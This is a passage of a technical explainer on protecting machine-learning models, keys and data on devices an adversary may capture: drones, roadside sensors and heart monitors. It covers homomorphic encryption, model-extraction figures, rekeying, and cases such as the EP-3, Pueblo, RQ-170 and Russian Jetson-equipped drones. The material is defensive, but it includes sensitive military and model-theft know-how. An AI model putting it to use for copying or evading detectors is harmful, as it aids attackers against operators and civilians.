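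*BioZKFHE* (2026), a system for matching encrypted biometric data, divides the proof of each multiplication into chunks. Proving a chunk of size 128 took 47 milliseconds, and proving one of size 512 took 171 milliseconds. If those sizes count polynomial coefficients, proving one multiplication at a ring degree of 32,768 would require 64 of the larger chunks and take about 11 seconds on a single process. Several processes can prove different chunks at once.

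Bootstrapping needs its own proof. Deo and Tremblay Thibault built and timed one for TFHE in *Verifiable Bootstrapping from Lattice-based Folding* (2026), so researchers now have proofs for the main parts of an encrypted network. Proving every frame of a video on a small board is still a long way off.

Protected hardware can instead verify the calculation. *Retained Encrypted Search with Certified Split Joins* (2026) describes Argos, a system that verifies FHE on commodity hardware and checks results before anyone decrypts them. Argos keeps verification separate from storage of the secret key, so a captor who defeats the hardware could forge results but would not automatically be able to read the data.

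Even a perfect proof shows only that the calculation was done correctly. A captor can point the camera at an empty field, let the drone run the correct detector, and send the base a valid proof that the detector found no trucks.

### Making a captured model less useful

*A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) contrasts cloud services, which can control access, with edge devices, which can be captured and have limited resources. An operator can still choose what a device reveals and which model it carries.

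The simplest precaution is to return only a label, without scores or probabilities, though this may not help much. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) explains that scores and probabilities carry more information than labels, so an attacker who sees them needs fewer queries to copy the model. But *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes an attack on a medical image classifier with 85.7 percent accuracy in which a copy trained on full scores reached 34.7 percent and one trained only on labels reached 36.3 percent. (The paper's text gives slightly higher figures for both, with labels still ahead.) Both copies were poor, probably because the attacker queried the model with pictures very different from those it was built to classify. Someone who captures a drone can use the right kind of pictures and learn the model's answers by watching which way the drone steers.

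A secure chip could count the runs and refuse to unlock the model after a set number. But an hour of video needs 36,000 runs, 45 times as many as Trieu and colleagues' larger attack used. A limit is more useful against attacks that collect emissions. If the drone needs the base's permission to continue after ten hours of flight, a captor gets at most 360,000 runs, about an eighth of the maximum that BarraCUDA needed on the Orin Nano. Any such limit works only if the captor cannot run the decrypted model without the counter.

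Giving the drones different models protects the rest of the fleet better. With five designs split equally among forty drones, one capture exposes the exact model on only seven others. The operator has to train and test all five, and the designs should not share a backbone or pretraining. A captor who obtains several designs can look for camouflage that fools them all, and that camouflage is also more likely to fool the remaining designs.

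Hardening every model in the same way may backfire. Adversarial training, which adds inputs designed to fool the model to its training data, can make a model harder to fool. But *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that inputs designed on models trained this way were better at fooling other models, especially those with the same training. A hardened detector could therefore be more useful to a captor than an ordinary one.

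Nasr and colleagues protected Gmail by scrambling the input with a secret key and a single round of the AES cipher before the network reads it. They trained the network on scrambled files. Even an attacker who had trained 512 copies with other keys and could change 50 bytes succeeded only 20 percent of the time. Someone who has the key and the model can still attack directly, so each drone would need its own key and its own trained network. The researchers also doubt that the method will work as well where patterns are subtler than those that distinguish file types. Scrambling an image could destroy the shapes a detector relies on.

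An operator can also put a less capable model on the drone. For example, the drone could carry a network that finds vehicles, while the base keeps the one that identifies their type. The captor then cannot copy the second network from the drone, but the drone cannot identify vehicle types when it loses its link. A free public model has no secret weights to protect, but an adversary who knows which model the drone uses can design camouflage without capturing anything, just as Nasr and colleagues could prepare their attack on Gmail from the published version of Magika. Training a small model privately avoids giving the adversary this advantage.

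## What do operators do today about devices that may be captured?

Armed forces that expect to lose equipment change their keys often, load only the keys a mission needs, and quickly replace any that an adversary may have taken. This protects radio traffic well but gives software, maps and recordings much less protection.

### A spy plane on Hainan

On April 1, 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with a US Navy EP-3E surveillance aircraft over the South China Sea. The damaged aircraft landed on the Chinese island of Hainan with 24 people aboard. The Navy and the National Security Agency (NSA), which is responsible for US government codes, spent a few months working out what China could have learned. The Intercept made their secret review, *10th Anniversary Edition EP 3 Damage Assessment*, public in *Snowden documents reveal scope of secrets exposed to China* (2017).

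The crew threw about 95 percent of the sensitive keys and codebooks out of the aircraft. They tore up most of the rest by hand and scattered the pieces around the cabin. US experts later showed that they could reassemble key tape torn this way, and China kept some of the scraps. Sixteen encryption devices stayed aboard, but the crew had erased their keys.

Losing the devices did little harm, because their designers had assumed that an enemy would eventually capture some. The secrecy of the messages depends on the key, which normally changes every day. Within 15 hours of the landing, the NSA had replaced every exposed communications key except one. If China had recorded American radio traffic in the Pacific and reassembled the tape, it could have read some messages from March 31 and April 1. But those days fell on a weekend, and the messages at risk were minor tactical reports. The Navy and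 NSA rated the overall damage from the lost keys and devices as low.

The exception was a GPS key that about 250,000 users around the world shared. Replacing it took 11 days, partly because nobody had ever done so worldwide. Receivers use the key to check that GPS data is genuine, so until April 12 China could in principle have sent those users false positions. Nobody noticed any anomalies.

The aircraft also carried signal-analysis equipment, computers, and technical data on the command signals of nearly 50 countries. The NSA couldn't make these useless by issuing a new key. The reviewers rated the damage to tactical signals intelligence as "medium", meaning significant but recoverable with a concerted effort, and suggested encrypting laptops so a captor couldn't use their contents. A drone's model weights resemble the analysis equipment more than the keys, because the operator can change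 a radio key overnight but needs much longer to train a different detector.

The reviewers concluded that the crew had time to throw out everything sensitive, and blamed poor training. A separate Navy investigation found no fault with the crew's performance, according to CBS News, but recommended regular practice in emergency destruction. A drone has no crew to train, so its designers have to automate the destruction.

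Replacing keys does not protect old messages if the old keys are captured too. When North Korea seized the American spy ship Pueblo in January 1968, the ship was carrying keys from the previous November and December, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Section V Cryptographic Damage Assessment*. Officials had apparently assumed it was not, and did not review the messages sent in those two months. They discovered the mistake nearly a year later, when they debriefed the crew.

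### A stealth drone in Iran

Much less is certain about the RQ-170 Sentinel, a CIA stealth drone that came down in Iran in December 2011. US officials publicly acknowledged little except that operators had lost control of a drone, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US considered missions to destroy RQ-170 Sentinel drone lost in Iran*.

Iran claimed to have hijacked the drone. An unnamed US official said it had malfunctioned and that Iran would find its data hard to exploit because of precautions taken with drones flown over hostile territory. The official gave no details of those precautions, according to the Associated Press' *Official US limits intel value drones*.

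In April 2012, General Amir Ali Hajizadeh of Iran's Revolutionary Guard said that his experts had got past the "codes and passwords" of a downed American stealth drone, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran's cyber prowess*. As evidence, he said it had flown over Osama bin Laden's hideout two weeks before bin Laden's death. This proves little, because American newspapers had already reported in May 2011 that stealth drones watched the hideout. US defense officials doubted that Iran could extract much useful data, according to PRI's *Iran says it 'cracked' codes of downed American stealth drone* (2012).

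That December, Hajizadeh told state television that Iran had decoded all the data and knew the drone's route "step by step" (Associated Press, 2012). Two months later, Iran broadcast footage that it said came from the drone (The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran airs footage allegedly from captured US drone*). If the footage is genuine, Iran got some of the drone's video, but it may not have broken any encryption, because the drone might have stored the video unencrypted or carried the key.

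### AI computers in Russian drones

Ukrainian investigators have examined several Russian weapons that contain Nvidia's Jetson Orin, the family of small computers used in many of the edge experiments. In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence agency took apart a Shahed-136 attack drone shot down over Sumy region and found a Jetson Orin and an infrared camera, as Khrystoforov (2025) reports in *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI*.

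The agency had already found the same computer in a smaller drone, the V2U. That drone probably navigates by comparing its camera images with stored pictures of the terrain, according to Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone*. The V2U also had a mobile-phone modem with a SIM card from a Ukrainian provider. This SIM card was a link credential that the captor's own side could cancel.

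The most detailed findings come from Molniya drones that Russia flew against the city of Zaporizhzhia in 2026. One of them killed three civilians near a petrol station on July 6. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reports that the drones had no antennas, and that some failed to explode and stayed intact. Because the computer in the July 6 drone was not encrypted, investigators could view its terrain images and see from its code which kinds of target it was trained to recognize, such as propane tanks.

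This evidence comes from one side in the war. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were Jetson Orins, but the confirmation doesn't cover the software. Reporters saw the wreckage of two drones, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article.

A Jetson alone does not prove that a weapon chooses its own targets. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine found one in the new S-71 cruise missile and wrote only that it "may indicate" the use of AI (*War&Sanctions* (2026)). Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026) lists the missile among weapons with AI capabilities, without that caution.

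Russia could easily have made the investigators' work harder. Nvidia's software for the Jetson supports disk encryption and secure boot. The Molniya had no radio, so its operators would have had to load the disk key at launch and keep it only in working memory. Anyone who recovered an unexploded drone after its battery ran down would then have found only encrypted images and code.

### Replacing a key by radio

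The EP-3 review recommended carrying only the keys needed for the mission and loading them electronically instead of from paper tape. The Navy already had a device for this that could hold many keys and erase them easily, but the crew had not brought it.

Armed forces can also replace keys during a mission, which they call over-the-air rekeying. The base encrypts the new key under a second key used only to protect other keys. If each of the forty drones has its own second key, the base can send the new fleet key to thirty-nine of them but not the captured one. At 100 bytes per message, this takes about 31 seconds over a 1-kilobit-per-second link. If all forty had the same second key, a captor who extracted it could decrypt the new fleet key too.

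The NSA has separate rules for stored data. Under its Commercial Solutions for Classified program, agencies can store classified data on commercial equipment if they encrypt it with two independent layers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the data. These layers protect a device that is switched off or locked, but they don't protect a drone that is running its detector, because both layers are already unlocked.

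US anti-tamper policy covers equipment that an adversary can take apart. Defense Department Directive 5200.47E requires weapons programs to protect critical technology from reverse engineering. The goal is to "prevent or delay" exploitation. The department does not publish the technical guidelines, so outsiders cannot judge how long a delay it expects.

For small drones, the simplest official advice is still CISA's recommendation to delete images and flight records after transferring them. A captured drone then carries only the data from its current flight, which this practice cannot protect.

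### What Apple encrypts on a phone

Apple uses homomorphic encryption (HE) on its phones to hide users' data from its own servers. Apple prefers to process data on the phone, but some features need information that only a server has. Enhanced Visual Search, for example, identifies landmarks in a user's photos by comparing them with a worldwide index.

A neural network on the phone first turns the part of the photo that may show a landmark into a list of numbers, so that similar scenes have similar lists. This network runs unencrypted. Suppose the photo's list is (0.6, 0.8), and the server has (0.8, 0.6) for one tower and (1, 0) for another. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products gives

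0.6·0.8 + 0.8·0.6 = 0.96 for the first tower, and 0.6·1 + 0.8·0 = 0.6 for the second.

The first tower is the better match. The phone sends its list encrypted, the server computes the scores without reading the list, and the phone decrypts the scores. Apple explains in *Combining machine learning and homomorphic encryption in the Apple ecosystem* that the server never has the decryption key. The scoring takes little computation because, like a linear flight controller, it has no activation functions.

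HE doesn't protect the photos from someone who steals the phone and can unlock it, because the phone holds both the key and the photos. The owner depends on the passcode and the phone's ordinary storage encryption to protect the photos if the phone is stolen.

### Three designs

The best place for a key depends on what the operator most wants to protect and how soon somebody needs the result. The table applies this to three devices.

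| | Reconnaissance drone without a link | Roadside sensor that only reports | Heart monitor with a phone nearby |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main thing to protect | Detector weights, map and saved images | List of vehicles the operator is looking for | Patient's heart trace |
| Deadline | Half a second to brake for a branch | One hour | One second for an alarm; next morning for full analysis |
| Method | Unencrypted detector in protected hardware | No detector aboard; ordinary encryption of readings | Unencrypted alarm on the monitor; HE for analysis by an outside company |
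| Who holds the decryption key | The drone for its weights and map; the base for saved images | The base | The hospital |
| What a captor can still get | Use of the detector, and possibly its weights | New readings, and use of the radio until the base revokes it | The alarm software and any readings not yet erased |

### The drone

A drone that has to recognize a branch and brake without help must hold the decryption key itself, so homomorphic encryption (HE) would not keep the key from a captor, and it could add minutes of delay. Running the drone's detector in a trusted execution environment (TEE) adds only a few milliseconds.

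The operator loads a new storage key from a plug-in token at launch and then removes the token, so the weights and map stay encrypted if the battery disconnects in the crash. If the battery stays connected, the captor can use the detector and has time to attack the trusted execution environment (TEE).

The drone encrypts each saved image with the base's public key and erases the original. Combining ML-KEM with an older elliptic-curve method, as CIRG's advice on hybrids suggests, adds about 1.1 kilobytes to each image, or around 2 percent of a 50-kilobyte compressed photograph.

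The map is harder to protect. Terrain images like those in the Molniya show where a drone was going, and those for the return flight may reveal its launch site. The drone could delete each outbound image after passing the terrain it shows, but it needs the return images to get home. The operator can limit what those images reveal by planning a landing some distance from the launch site and loading return images only for the route to that landing site.

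### The roadside sensor

Suppose the sensor records the sound of each passing vehicle and summarizes it in 96 one-byte numbers. Operators at the base want to know whether any vehicle is a particular type of missile launcher, and don't want a captor to find out which type they are looking for.

The sensor could do this under HE. The base would encrypt the 96 weights of a simple detector, and the sensor would multiply each weight by the matching reading and add the products. With a ring degree of 2,048 and a 54-bit modulus, the encrypted weights take up about 28 kilobytes. The sensor needs no evaluation keys, and it can shrink the encrypted score to about 4 kilobytes, which takes 33 seconds to send at 1 kilobit per second.

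Sending the 96 numbers is faster. With ordinary hybrid encryption they take up about 1.2 kilobytes and can be sent in 10 seconds, and the base can then run a detector of any size. The device holds no weights, encrypted or not, for a captor to steal. HE would save transmission time if the reading were a 50-kilobyte photograph, which takes nearly seven minutes to send, but a weighted sum of pixels is poor at recognizing missile launchers.

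With a one-hour deadline, the sensor can send one fixed-size message every hour, with room for 100 vehicles. Sending it takes about 86 seconds and does not reveal how many vehicles have passed. The sensor erases each reading once it has encrypted it, so only the base can read old readings. A captor can still play recordings of trucks to the sensor, and the base will receive correctly encrypted reports of vehicles that never passed. Comparing reports from neighbouring sensors might expose this.

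### The heart monitor

An alarm must sound within about a second even if the phone is in another room, so the monitor itself runs a small unencrypted neural network that checks each beat and marks suspicious ones. The monitor encrypts the full trace with the hospital's ordinary public key and passes it to the phone, which forwards it but cannot read it. At 140 two-byte measurements per beat, a day's trace is about 24 megabytes.

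The hospital doesn't need HE if it analyses the trace itself, but HE lets it use an outside company's neural network without showing the company any patient data. The monitor's processor would take seconds to encrypt each beat under HE, so the monitor sends the suspicious beats to the phone over an ordinary encrypted link. The phone encrypts them with the hospital's HE public key, uploads them to the company and erases its copies. The company's server runs the neural network on the ciphertexts and sends the results to the hospital.

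At the estimated 40 to 60 seconds per heartbeat for LeNet-5, one server could process 480 to 720 heartbeats in an eight-hour night. To get answers sooner, the hospital could run the network jointly with the company using multi-party computation, which averaged about one second per heartbeat with LeNet-5 in a simulation by Trieu and colleagues.

Keeping the secret key at the hospital instead of on the phone prevents a thief from decrypting earlier uploads. The patient then has to get results from the hospital, which can send a short report to the phone. A thief who unlocks the phone can read that report, but not the trace behind it.

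Uploading only the suspicious beats also limits what the company could read if somebody later found a practical attack on HE.
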